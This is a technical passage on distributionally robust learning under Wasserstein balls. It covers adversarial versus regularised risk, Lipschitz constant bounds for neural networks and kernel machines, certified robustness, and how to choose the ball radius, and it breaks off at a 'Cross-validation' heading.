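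Nature's problem here is a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a limited space with the most valuable items and may take only part of the last one. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) credits this reduction to Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright. For a neural network, finding the distances is hard, but the allocation is easy once they are known.

The difference between the budgets also affects which linear classifier a learner prefers. With z = y⟨w, x⟩ as before, a shift of length r can lower z by at most r‖w‖_*, so with the hinge loss the adversarial risk is

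average of max( 0, 1 − z + r‖w‖_* ),

while the worst-case risk over the transport ball, with fixed labels, is

average of max( 0, 1 − z ) + r‖w‖_*.

The adversarial risk equals the regularised risk if no training point has z above 1. If every point has z of at least 1 + r‖w‖_*, the adversarial risk is zero, its minimum. The robust Bayes objective still includes the full penalty, so smaller weights may lower it even if they raise some training losses. Lipschitz regularisation and adversarial training can therefore produce different models, even when the loss is convex and the worst-case risk over the transport ball exactly equals the regularised risk.

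### An adversary who can divide the budget

A stronger adversary could give each point its own allowance, provided that the allowances average at most r. Write g(ω) for the allowance at ω. Theorem 2 of Cranko and colleagues concerns the highest risk that this adversary can cause:

sup over g ≥ 0 with E_μ(g) ≤ r of E_μ( sup over ω′ within g(ω) of ω of f(ω′) ) ≤ worst-case risk.

Setting g = r everywhere gives the ordinary adversarial risk, so this quantity lies between the adversarial risk and the worst-case risk. The theorem requires the ground cost to be a norm. It gives an equality if the loss is continuous and μ is non-atomic with compact support. Non-atomic means no single outcome has positive probability. In ℝ^d, compact support means μ puts all its probability in a closed and bounded set.

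An empirical distribution gives every training point probability 1/N, so it consists entirely of atoms. Cranko and colleagues write that empirical distributions satisfy the assumption because any finite set is compact. This shows that the support is compact, but the assumption also rules out atoms, and the equality can fail when the distribution has them.

The hinge-loss example with training points at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 and r = 0.1 is a counterexample. Its loss is continuous and its support is compact, but moving whole points raises the risk only to 0.133, below the worst-case risk of 0.2.

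If the three points are replaced with a uniform distribution between 0.6 and 1.0, the adversary can pick any small share q of the outcomes and move them 0.1/q to the left, leaving their neighbours in place. The risk approaches 0.2 as q shrinks. The adversary doesn't need to split any outcome, because treating neighbours differently has the same effect as splitting a point when there is a continuum of outcomes.

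This works for non-atomic distributions in general. Given any two rules for moving outcomes, a theorem of Lyapunov lets the adversary achieve any mixture of their average transport costs and average losses by following one rule on a suitable set of outcomes and the other rule elsewhere. The adversary can therefore match what Nature achieves by splitting. Cranko and colleagues' proof instead starts from a worst-case distribution. No such distribution exists in the uniform example, because all the data lie on the flat part of the loss, so their proof doesn't cover this case even though the equality holds.

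For a large training set, it may matter little whether an adversary must move each training point whole or can choose any distribution in the ball. Staib and Jegelka bound the gap between the two by LD/N, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, D is the farthest that any point moves, and N is the number of training points. Their bound simplifies a result in Gao and Kleywegt's *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. If each training point is replaced with K copies of probability 1/(NK) that can move separately, the bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/(NK).

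These bounds are informative when D is limited, as it is for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. On an unbounded space with plain distance as the cost, Nature can move probability mass farther by moving less of it, so there may be no finite D.

### A ball that limits every move

Adversarial risk is the worst-case expected loss over all distributions reachable from μ without moving any probability mass farther than r. These distributions form the ball of radius r in the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures a transport plan by its longest move rather than its average move.

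Every plan in this ball moves each starting point by at most r, so the expected loss cannot exceed the adversarial risk. The adversary's own shifts attain or approach that value, so the worst-case expected loss over the ball equals the adversarial risk. This holds even when the distribution has atoms, because splitting a point brings no advantage when each piece has the same limit and the best destination for one piece is the best for all. Kuhn and colleagues prove the equality for upper semicontinuous losses on a compact space, and trace it to work by Gao and co-authors in 2017. *Adversarial flows* (2024) handles labelled data with a transport distance that acts like the ∞-Wasserstein distance on inputs and does not allow labels to change.

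Kuhn and colleagues also describe this set as a transport ball of radius zero, with a ground cost of 0 for moves of at most r and 1 for longer moves. Probability mass can then move a distance of up to r, but no further. Adversarial training therefore also applies the robust Bayes rule, with a different ground cost from the one that produces the Lipschitz penalty.

The p-Wasserstein distances connect the two sets. If the radius in units of distance stays the same, the ball shrinks as p grows, because higher powers penalise long moves more heavily. For the five images above and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case risk falls as follows:

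| Order p | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0.395 |
| 10 | 0.217 |
| ∞ | 0.2 |

Stefansson and colleagues study the same progression for linear regression with squared error. In the earlier example with errors of 1 and 7, the worst-case risk was 36 for p = 2. With p = ∞ and the same radius of 0.5 in units of distance, each error grows by 1 and the risk is 34. They find that several properties hold for every p from 2 to ∞. For example, when a linear model has enough parameters to fit the data exactly, minimising the worst-case risk over a sufficiently small radius always gives the exact fit with the smallest weight norm.

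The smaller ball gives a weaker guarantee about unseen data. Staib and Jegelka point out that if the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the empirical one, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ around the empirical distribution contains every distribution obtained by shifting outcomes of the true one by up to ε₂. The worst-case risk over this larger ball therefore bounds the adversarial risk both on the training set and under the true distribution.

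This argument applies for any p, but the ε₁ it needs can be much larger for p = ∞. Suppose the true distribution puts half its probability in each of two tight clusters 10 apart, and a sample of 100 has 51 points in one cluster and 49 in the other. One per cent of the probability must then cross the gap, which adds 0.1 to the cost for p = 1 but requires a radius of about 10 for p = ∞. Adversarial training on images typically uses small radii. It protects the training points themselves, but the p = ∞ ball at such a radius would seldom contain the true distribution. If transport cannot change labels, even the p = 1 ball contains the true distribution only when the label frequencies in the sample exactly match the true ones.

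### How close the risks were in a simulation

Cranko and colleagues compared the two ends of the chain of inequalities in a simulation with MNIST images and 100 random sums of Gaussian bumps. They plotted each function as a dot, with adversarial risk on the horizontal axis and regularised risk on the vertical axis. They conclude that their bounds are "tight in practice" because the dots lie close to the diagonal.

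The distance from the diagonal is the sum of three gaps: between a fixed and a divided budget, between the divided budget and the full transport ball, and between the worst-case and regularised risks. None of these can be negative, so if the sum is small, all three are small. The measurement is only approximate, because projected gradient descent may miss the worst shift, which raises the measured sum, and underestimating the Lipschitz constant lowers it.

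Closeness to the diagonal can also be misleading because both axes include the average loss before any shift. Suppose a function has an average loss of 8, a penalty of 1 and an actual increase under attack of 0.5. Its dot is at (8.5, 9), which looks close to the diagonal on a plot that runs from 0 to 10, although the penalty is twice the increase. Plotting the penalty against the increase would test the bound more directly.

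The choice of functions may also favour a small gap. A Gaussian bump is steepest one bandwidth from its centre, where the bandwidth is the parameter that sets its width. The bandwidth here is the median distance between pairs of images, so a typical image lies near the steepest part of many of the bumps. Training, by contrast, tends to move data to flat, low regions of the loss, as with the hinge-loss points at 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, for which the adversarial risk is zero and the regularised risk is 0.2.

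### Training against a distributional adversary

Recent work has used larger balls to train and test neural networks. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, call an adversary with a fixed limit for each image "pointwise" and one with a budget shared across images "distributional". Their distributional adversary uses p = 2. For a small radius δ, it shifts each image by δ times the norm of its loss gradient, divided by the root mean square of these norms over the training set. An image whose gradient norm is twice this average therefore moves 2δ.

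The attack also needs a suitable loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps rising after the model has made an error, so an adversary who maximises it may use budget on images that are already misclassified. Bai and colleagues attack with a loss that is flat on such images, leaving the budget for the others, and return to cross-entropy to update the network. The shared budget complicates training because each image's shift depends on all the others. To handle this, Bai and colleagues estimate the average gradient norm from a random tenth of the training set and give each small batch its own part of the budget. Their method made networks that already resisted pointwise attacks more resistant to distributional ones while preserving the original robustness.

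*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) discusses a common alternative that replaces the limit with a penalty, which amounts to fixing the multiplier λ from the duality theorem instead of the radius r. Bai and colleagues note that a given λ may suit some radius without necessarily being close to right for the one the learner wants.

Le and colleagues raise a more basic problem that affects every p from 1 to ∞, and therefore ordinary adversarial training too. Training minimises the worst case of a loss such as cross-entropy, but the goal is usually a low worst-case error rate. They prove that the two criteria always rank models in the same order only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error indicator plus a constant that may depend on the label. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss do not have this form.

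The rankings can differ drastically. Suppose there are two labels and two models whose predictions are constant within r of each training point, so the adversary has no effect. The first model gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 at every point. It makes no errors, and its cross-entropy is 0.691. The second gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 99% of the points and 0.999 on the rest. It misclassifies 99% of the points, but its cross-entropy is 0.688, so it ranks higher under the adversarial training objective.

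This is an extreme case, but Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained networks whose order by estimated worst-case risk reversed when they switched from cross-entropy to the error rate. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, using attacks that can divide a training point's probability among several altered images. These attacks give only lower bounds on the worst-case risks, so the order of the exact risks may not reverse.

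## Computing and enforcing the Lipschitz constant

Training with the penalty requires the Lipschitz constant of the loss or an upper bound on it. For a linear model, the constant can be computed from a norm of the weights. For a neural network, no efficient algorithm can compute it exactly unless P = NP, so researchers bound the constant from above or restrict the network so that its constant cannot exceed a known limit.

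### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that finding the constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Their proof uses networks that add up m hidden units,

h(x) = max(0, ⟨a₁, x⟩) + … + max(0, ⟨a_m, x⟩),

where the vectors a₁, …, a_m are linearly independent. In any region where the same units are active, h is linear, and its slope is the length of the sum of the active units' vectors. Linear independence ensures that, for every subset of units, some input activates that subset and no others. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can produce.

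With a₁ = (3, 0) and a₂ = (−2, 2), the first unit alone gives a slope of 3, the second alone gives 2.83, and both together give 2.24, so the Lipschitz constant is the largest of these, 3. With 50 units there are about 10¹⁵ subsets. Finding the subset whose vectors have the longest sum is equivalent to maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is NP-hard.

A numerical search for the steepest gradient gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the penalty uses an underestimate, the regularised risk is no longer guaranteed to be at least the worst-case risk.

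### The product of layer norms

The usual upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a linear layer is the operator norm of its weight matrix W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, list efficient ways to compute it for three norms. It is the largest column sum of absolute weights for the ℓ1 norm and the largest row sum of absolute weights for the ℓ∞ norm. For the Euclidean norm, it is the largest singular value, which the power method approximates by repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose. ReLU and most other common activations have a constant of 1, so they leave the product unchanged.

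This bound can be loose, as the earlier example with two linear layers showed, and the slack can grow with depth. A network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first matrix sends x to (x, −x) and has norm √2, and the second adds the two units and also has norm √2. The bound is therefore 2, although the Lipschitz constant of |x| is 1. The bound is loose because it allows for both hidden units being active at once, which cannot happen for any input. Feeding the output into a second copy of the network leaves the function unchanged, because | |x| | = |x|, but doubles the bound. With ten copies, the bound is 1,024 and the true constant is still 1.

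Scaman and Virmaux measured the gap in trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a grid search finds the steepest slope quite accurately.

| Layers | Grid search | Scaman and Virmaux's tighter bound | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.56 | 21.5 | 33.0 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 72.9 | 134 |
| 7 | 6.51 | 130 | 295 |
| 10 | 17.1 | 2,463 | 19,248 |

The product of spectral norms is exact only if every activation layer turns the direction one matrix stretches most into the direction the next stretches most. In wide layers with random directions, Scaman and Virmaux show that the activation can achieve only about 1/π of full alignment, so each activation layer could make the product too large by a factor of about 3. They account for misalignment between neighbouring layers, which lowers the bound for AlexNet, an early image classifier, from 36 million to about 5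 million. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a reduction from 35.45 to 13.58 on CIFAR-10 with a newer method.

The product depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute, so a learner can look for weights that make it small during training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, compared two small CIFAR-10 networks that both had 45% accuracy. The one trained with limits on its weight matrices had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, versus 7,619 for the other, and kept more of its accuracy under adversarial attack.

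### A bound for kernel machines

Cranko and colleagues avoid the product by using a different kind of model. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training points,

h(x) = γ₁ k(x₁, x) + … + γ_N k(x_N, x).

For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2σ²)), each term is a bump of width σ centred on a training point. Sums of these bumps can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. Training adjusts only the weights γ, and h is linear in them, so limiting the slope of h at a given point is a convex constraint on the weights.

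The Lipschitz limit is hard to enforce because it must hold everywhere. If a learner imposes it at randomly chosen points, the number needed can grow exponentially with the dimension. Cranko and colleagues illustrate this with h(x) = ½⟨v, x⟩² on the unit ball, which is steepest at the two points where the line along v meets the ball's surface. In high dimensions, random points almost never land near them.

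Their solution uses an inner product between functions that every kernel defines. With this inner product, the value of a function at x equals its inner product with the bump k(x, ·), which has length 1. For the kernels they consider, the partial derivatives g₁, …, g_d of h belong to the same space of functions, so

‖∇h(x)‖² = ⟨g₁, k(x, ·)⟩² + … + ⟨g_d, k(x, ·)⟩².

Replacing the bump with an arbitrary function φ of length 1 can only raise the maximum of the right-hand side. The new maximum is the largest eigenvalue of the d × d matrix with entries ⟨g_i, g_j⟩, so its square root is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of h.

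An older bound uses the length of h itself. For a Gaussian kernel, the constant is at most this length divided by σ. Cranko and colleagues compared the two bounds on 100 random functions and found the eigenvalue bound tighter, but this is not always so. Take two bumps of width 1 in one dimension, centred at 0 and 1:

| Function | True constant | Eigenvalue bound | Length bound |
|---|---|---|---|
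| Sum of the bumps | 0.95 | 1.41 | 1.79 |
| Difference of the bumps | 0.88 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

### Estimating the eigenvalue

Cranko and colleagues estimate the matrix entries with the Nyström approximation. It replaces each function with its projection onto the span of a few bumps, centred at sample points called landmarks. Computing the projection requires only the function's values at the landmarks.

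Applying this approximation to all d dimensions at once would again need exponentially many landmarks in general. But a Gaussian kernel is a product of one-dimensional kernels, one per coordinate, and a partial derivative affects only one factor. The off-diagonal entries of the matrix therefore have exact formulas, and each diagonal entry needs only a one-dimensional approximation.

Projection can shorten a function but never lengthen it, so the approximate entries on the diagonal are too small. Cranko and colleagues prove that with about 1/ε² random landmarks, ignoring logarithmic factors, the true eigenvalue is at most L² + ε with high probability if the approximate one is at most L². The number of landmarks needed depends on the number of dimensions only through a logarithm.

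The theorem assumes that a small number of the one-dimensional kernel's eigenfunctions capture almost all of each bump and its derivative, and that those eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded. Cranko and colleagues verify both assumptions for periodic kernels and for a Gaussian kernel that they cut off and repeat periodically outside the range of the data. They leave open whether as few samples suffice for kernels without the product form.

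For these two families, however, the approximation is unnecessary. Cranko and colleagues introduce it because, they write, the inner product of two derivatives differs from the mixed second derivative of the kernel. The two are equal for any smooth kernel that depends only on the difference between its arguments, as both of these do. Moving the point of evaluation to the right then has the same effect as moving the bump's centre to the left, and the two minus signs cancel in the inner product. For one-dimensional Gaussian bumps whose centres are a distance s apart, it equals

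(1/σ²) · (1 − s²/σ²) · exp(−s²/(2σ²)).

This formula gives the eigenvalue bounds in the table above. With it, a learner can compute the whole matrix exactly and needs no landmarks.

The training algorithm in the paper chooses its landmarks greedily:

1. Start with a few random landmarks (15 in the experiments).
2. Train a support vector machine with the approximate eigenvalue limited to L².
3. Search for the input where the trained function is steepest, starting from ten random points, and add the inputs found to the landmarks.
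4. Repeat from step 2 until the steepest slope found is below L.

In a test on 400 images of the digits 0 and 1, with L = 3, this version needed far fewer landmarks than the version that chose them at random. It was also more efficient than limiting the slope directly at the chosen points. But the theorem covers random landmarks, not greedy ones, and the search in step 3 can stop at a local maximum, so the final L is an estimate of the Lipschitz constant rather than a certified bound.

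### The 2021 experiments

Cranko and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, they first used a trained residual network to convert each photograph into 512 features. The attacks changed these features directly, so the CIFAR-10 results do not measure robustness to changes in the photographs.

The baselines were Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal. They had three hidden layers of 1,024 units and used either ReLU or MaxMin, an activation that sorts pairs of values. The attacks ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 1 to 6 or to a change of 0.1 to 0.6 per coordinate. All methods limited the Lipschitz constant to L = 100 for the Euclidean attacks and L = 1,000 for the per-coordinate attacks.

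The Gaussian kernel machine was more accurate than both Parseval networks on all three datasets and against both kinds of attack. A second kernel, without the product form, did about as well as the ReLU network. Some defences appear robust only because they hide the gradients that an attack follows. To check for this, Cranko and colleagues confirmed that larger attacks succeeded more often and that unlimited attacks drove accuracy very low.

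The limits on L were too loose to guarantee this robustness. The kernel machines used a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. This loss is at least 1 on every error, so a bound on the average loss limits the error rate only if the bound is below 1. The penalty r · L alone ranges from 100 to 600 over the attacks tested.

A calculation for individual images leads to the same conclusion. If the vector of scores has Euclidean Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2 · L per unit of distance. With L = 100 and a margin of 1, this guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a distance of 0.007. A guarantee at a distance of 1 would require a margin of 141, but the hinge loss does not reward margins above 1. The robustness in the experiments must therefore come from something else, such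 as scores that change slowly near the test points or attacks that failed to find the worst changes.

### Penalising the constant or fixing it

These experiments set a limit on the Lipschitz constant, whereas the robust Bayes derivation adds r times the constant to the average loss. The two approaches are related but can produce different models.

A model that minimises the penalised objective has the lowest average loss among all models whose Lipschitz constant is no larger than its own, so every penalised solution also minimises the average loss under some limit on the constant. If the average loss and the constant are both convex in the model's weights, as they are for the kernel machine with a hinge loss, then under standard conditions each limit also has a penalty coefficient that gives the same solution. That coefficient depends on the data and is known only after training.

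Neural networks are not convex in their weights, so there may be no penalty weight r that selects the same model as a given limit on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose that three models have constants of 0, 1 and 2 and average losses of 1, 0.8 and 0. A learner that limits the constant to 1 picks the second model. A learner that instead adds r times the constant to the loss prefers the second model to the first only if r is below 0.2, and to the third only if r is above 0.8, so no value of r selects it.

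The derivation covers the penalty. The upper bound also applies under a fixed limit. If the Lipschitz constant of the loss is at most L, the worst-case risk is at most the average loss plus rL, for every r. But minimising the average loss under the limit does not in general give the robust Bayes act for a chosen r, even when the worst-case risk equals the penalised risk for every model.

Some penalties act as approximate limits. Parseval networks penalise the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which pulls the singular values of W towards 1, from below as well as from above. Gouk and colleagues use a strict limit on the norm of each layer. In their experiments, this limit was not competitive as the only regulariser but worked well combined with others, especially when training data were scarce.

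### Networks with a constant of 1

Most current work on certified robustness with Lipschitz bounds limits the network's constant to 1 by limiting each layer's constant to 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish two ways to do this exactly. The first computes each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters with a formula whose output always satisfies the layer's bound. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ. The second starts with orthogonal weight matrices and changes the optimiser so that every step keeps them orthogonal.

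An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so it stretches every direction equally, and the misalignment that loosens the product bound cannot occur between orthogonal layers. The activation still matters, because the ReLU network for |x| had a product of 2, and scaling it down to meet a limit of 1 would leave |x|/2. Designers therefore often choose activations that preserve lengths, such as sorting or taking absolute values. They can also use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that ReLU networks with such connections can approximate any single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed and bounded set.

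When the network's Lipschitz constant is 1, the margin divided by √2 is a certified radius, meaning that no change to the input with a smaller Euclidean length can alter the prediction. Computing this radius takes one run of the network. A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the constant is known. Brau and colleagues show an ordinary network whose margin on a CIFAR-10 image falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

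Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some chosen size. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report these percentages for CIFAR-10:

| Network | Generated training images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
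| BRONet | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. A radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 steps, or every value to change by about 0.65 of a step.

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, certified accuracy is lower. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks with two billion weights for radii of 36/255 and 1. The first has 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. The second has 41.0% and 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for an earlier network. Training for the larger radius lowers ordinary accuracy by 16 percentage points. AOL shows a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10, where it has the highest certified accuracy at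 108/255 without generated images but the lowest ordinary accuracy.

Larger models and more training data can both raise certified accuracy. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width of LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, a larger version had higher ordinary accuracy but lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the small training set. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

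Certified accuracy assumes an adversary with the same limit for every image, so it gives a stronger guarantee than holds over the transport ball with plain distance. Take the last network in the table, with fixed labels, r = 36/255 and the test images as the reference distribution. The adversary can raise the error rate to at most 18.3%. Nature can divide its budget unevenly and move some images past their certified radii. Suppose each image's distance from an error is only the largest radius in the table at which it is certified. Nature can then cause errors on all the images without a certificate at 108/255 and just over a third of the rest, for a worst-case error rate of about 65%. The true rate may be lower, since many images are farther from an error than their certificates guarantee.

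Certificates also depend on correct software. The power method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping it early underestimates the constant and overstates the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which flawed software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

### Transformers

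Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pose a further problem. They represent a text as a sequence of vectors called tokens, and their self-attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights depend on products between tokens, so a layer's slope grows with the size of its inputs.

Suppose that attention acts on two tokens that are single numbers, x and b, and replaces x with an average of the two, with weights proportional to exp(x · x) and exp(x · b). At x = 0 the weights are equal, and the slope of the result with respect to x is ½ + b²/4. This slope is 1.5 when b = 2 and 100.5 when b = 20, and it grows without bound as b increases, so no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

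*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) explains that the constant is finite if the inputs stay within a ball. A learner can then use the upper bound on the worst-case risk if Nature is restricted to the same ball. Another remedy replaces the products with squared distances between tokens. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound does not depend on input size but grows with the sequence length n, roughly as √n · log n.

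Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with 145 million weights on internet text while enforcing a bound on their Lipschitz constant. A transformer with a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. A constrained transformer matched the baseline only when its bound was 10²⁶⁴, which makes the penalty useless for any realistic radius. The true constant may be far smaller. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in this transformer was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

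Randomised smoothing gives a known Lipschitz constant without changing the architecture. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and records how often the model predicts each class. For any model, a fixed transformation of each class's probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Each prediction requires many runs of the model, and the certificate holds only with high probability.

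For text, Euclidean distance between token vectors may also be the wrong ground cost, because writers change characters or words. A 2025 method by Brau and colleagues bounds each layer's constant relative to a version of edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions. It certifies how many edits a prediction can withstand. Since the upper bound on the worst-case risk holds for any ground cost, such a constant also gives a valid penalty for a transport ball defined by this edit distance.

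## How large the ball should be

The radius r is the weight on the Lipschitz penalty, so any rule for choosing one also sets the other. Some rules are meant to protect against an unrepresentative sample, and others against a change in the source of the data. These rules can give radii that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Containing the true distribution

The most direct rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution P with high probability, say 95%. When the ball contains P, the true expected loss of every model is at most its worst-case risk, however complex the class of models is. The robust Bayes act also cannot be much worse than the best model. If f₀ is the loss of the best model, the act's true expected loss is at most E_μ(f₀) + r · lip(f₀), and E_μ(f₀) is at most E_P(f₀) + r · lip(f₀). The act's expected loss therefore exceeds the best model's by at most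 2r · lip(f₀). Kuhn and colleagues describe several such bounds, which depend on the best model and not on the size of the class.

The drawback is the radius this requires. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues take it from a 2015 theorem of Fournier and Guillin. With at least two features and a large enough sample, the ball contains P with probability at least 1 − η if

r = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/(n+1)),

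where n is the number of features and the label accounts for the extra 1. The theorem assumes that extreme outcomes are very rare, as they are for bounded or Gaussian data, and the constants c₁ and c₂ depend on how rare. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, n is 784. With N = 10,000, the factor N^(−1/785) is about 0.99, while a square-root rate would give 0.01. Halving the radius would take 2^785 times as much data, a number with 237 digits.

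A better proof could not remove this dependence on n in general. Suppose outcomes are uniform on a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the cost be the largest change in any coordinate. The points within 0.49 of a given training point fill a cube with sides of at most 0.98, whose volume is at most 0.98^784, or about 0.00000013. The cubes around 10,000 training points therefore cover at most 0.13% of the space. Nearly all the probability is more than 0.49 from every training point, so the transportation cost between μ and P is at least 0.48. With a billion training points, it would still be at least 0.47.

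A radius this large can make the zero weight vector optimal. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss and fixed labels, the average loss is at least 1 − ⟨w, m⟩, where m is the average of y · x over the training data. The regularised risk is therefore at least 1 + (r − ‖m‖) · ‖w‖_*, so w = 0 is optimal once r reaches ‖m‖. With two equally common classes of images and pixel values between 0 and 1, m is half the difference between the two average images. The largest entry of m can reach 0.5 only if some pixel is always white in one class and always black in the other.

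Real images are far from uniform, and their distribution may have a much lower effective dimension. *Learning Distributionally Robust First-Order Methods for Convex Optimization* (2026) uses a radius of this type to train optimisation algorithms, with a guarantee that holds for all parameter settings in a bounded set. It calls the rate conservative when the dimension is high and N is moderate, and notes that sharper rates can depend on the intrinsic dimension. Even a sharper rate would not justify the usual penalty for classifiers, because a ball with fixed labels rarely contains P.

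### Bounding the risk of the models considered

A learner can do with less than a ball that contains P. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, the ball contains P exactly when

E_P(f) ≤ E_μ(f) + r · lip(f)

for every Lipschitz function f. One such function is the distance to the nearest training point, which is zero on all the training data but averages at least 0.48 in the cube example. No linear model has a loss of this shape, so a learner who considers only linear models can use a smaller ball.

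For one model fixed in advance, the radius can be very small. Let σ be the standard deviation of its loss. By the central limit theorem, the average training loss falls short of the true expected loss by more than 1.645σ/√N in only about 5% of large samples. The inequality above therefore holds in the other 95% if

r = 1.645 · σ / (lip(f) · √N).

The ratio σ/lip(f) cannot exceed the root-mean-square distance of outcomes from any fixed point, so this distance limits the radius needed, even for steep losses. With N = 10,000, the radius r is 0.016 times σ/lip(f).

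But the learner picks a model after seeing the data, so the inequality must hold for all candidates at once. With 1,000 candidates, allowing each a failure probability of 0.005% is enough, which raises the factor from 1.645 to 3.89. The radius depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so it can keep its square-root rate even for infinite families that a finite set of models approximates well.

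Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove a result of this type for linear models. They assume that the loss L is Lipschitz, that extreme outcomes are rare, and that the weights come from a bounded set, which for classification must also exclude a region around zero. The required radius is then proportional to 1/√N, apart from a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of training points. Halving the radius therefore takes about four times as much data, regardless of the number of features n. But the theorem applies only when N is at least (16n/c)², where c depends on the tails of the distribution. If c were 1, a model with 784 features would need about 157 million training points.

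Gao's finite-sample guarantees go beyond linear models. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, Gao first bounds the risk of each model separately, using inequalities that relate transportation cost to the fluctuations of a sample average. Gao then extends the bound to all the models together, using a measure of the complexity of the class. This allows a smaller radius, but the learner must again limit the complexity of the class, which the first rule did not require. *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization* (2025) describes a wider move from sets that contain P to direct limits on the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted one.

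Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used a simulation to measure how the radius should shrink as the number of training points, N, grows. They trained support vector machines on a synthetic problem with 20 features and N between 10 and 1,000, running 1,000 trials with 100,000 test points each. They recorded the radius with the lowest test error, the radius chosen by cross-validation, and the smallest radius whose worst-case risk exceeded the test loss in at least 95% of trials. All three fell roughly as 1/√N, although the simulation placed no limits on the weights. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) repeats the comparison for quantile regression with the 2-Wasserstein distance and finds the same rate for all three.

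### Keeping the best weights plausible

Blanchet and colleagues instead choose the smallest ball that, with probability 1 − α, contains some distribution for which the truly best weights are optimal. That distribution does not have to be P.

When a mean is estimated under squared error, the true mean is optimal for any distribution that has this mean. With squared distance as the transportation cost, shifting every point by the same amount gives the sample this mean at the lowest cost, which equals the squared error of the sample mean. In 95% of large samples, the sample mean is within 1.96σ/√N of the true mean, where σ is now the standard deviation of the outcomes, so √r can be 1.96σ/√N. The shifted sample may differ from P in every respect except its mean.

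In linear regression, the best weights make the average of the error times each feature equal to zero. Nature therefore has to correct only n averages, not a whole distribution. For the square-root Lasso with many features, Blanchet and colleagues derive the coefficient

√r = π/(π − 2) · Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2n)) / √N

under regularity conditions, where Φ⁻¹ gives the quantiles of the standard normal distribution. With N = 10,000, n = 784 and α = 5%, this is 0.11. The number of features enters only through the square root of its logarithm. On simulated and real data, the rule performed about as well as cross-validation without the need to train the model at many different radii.

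This rule gives a confidence region that contains both the best weights and the robust Bayes act with probability 1 − α. Unlike the first rule, it does not require the worst-case risk to exceed the true loss of every model.

### Cross-validation

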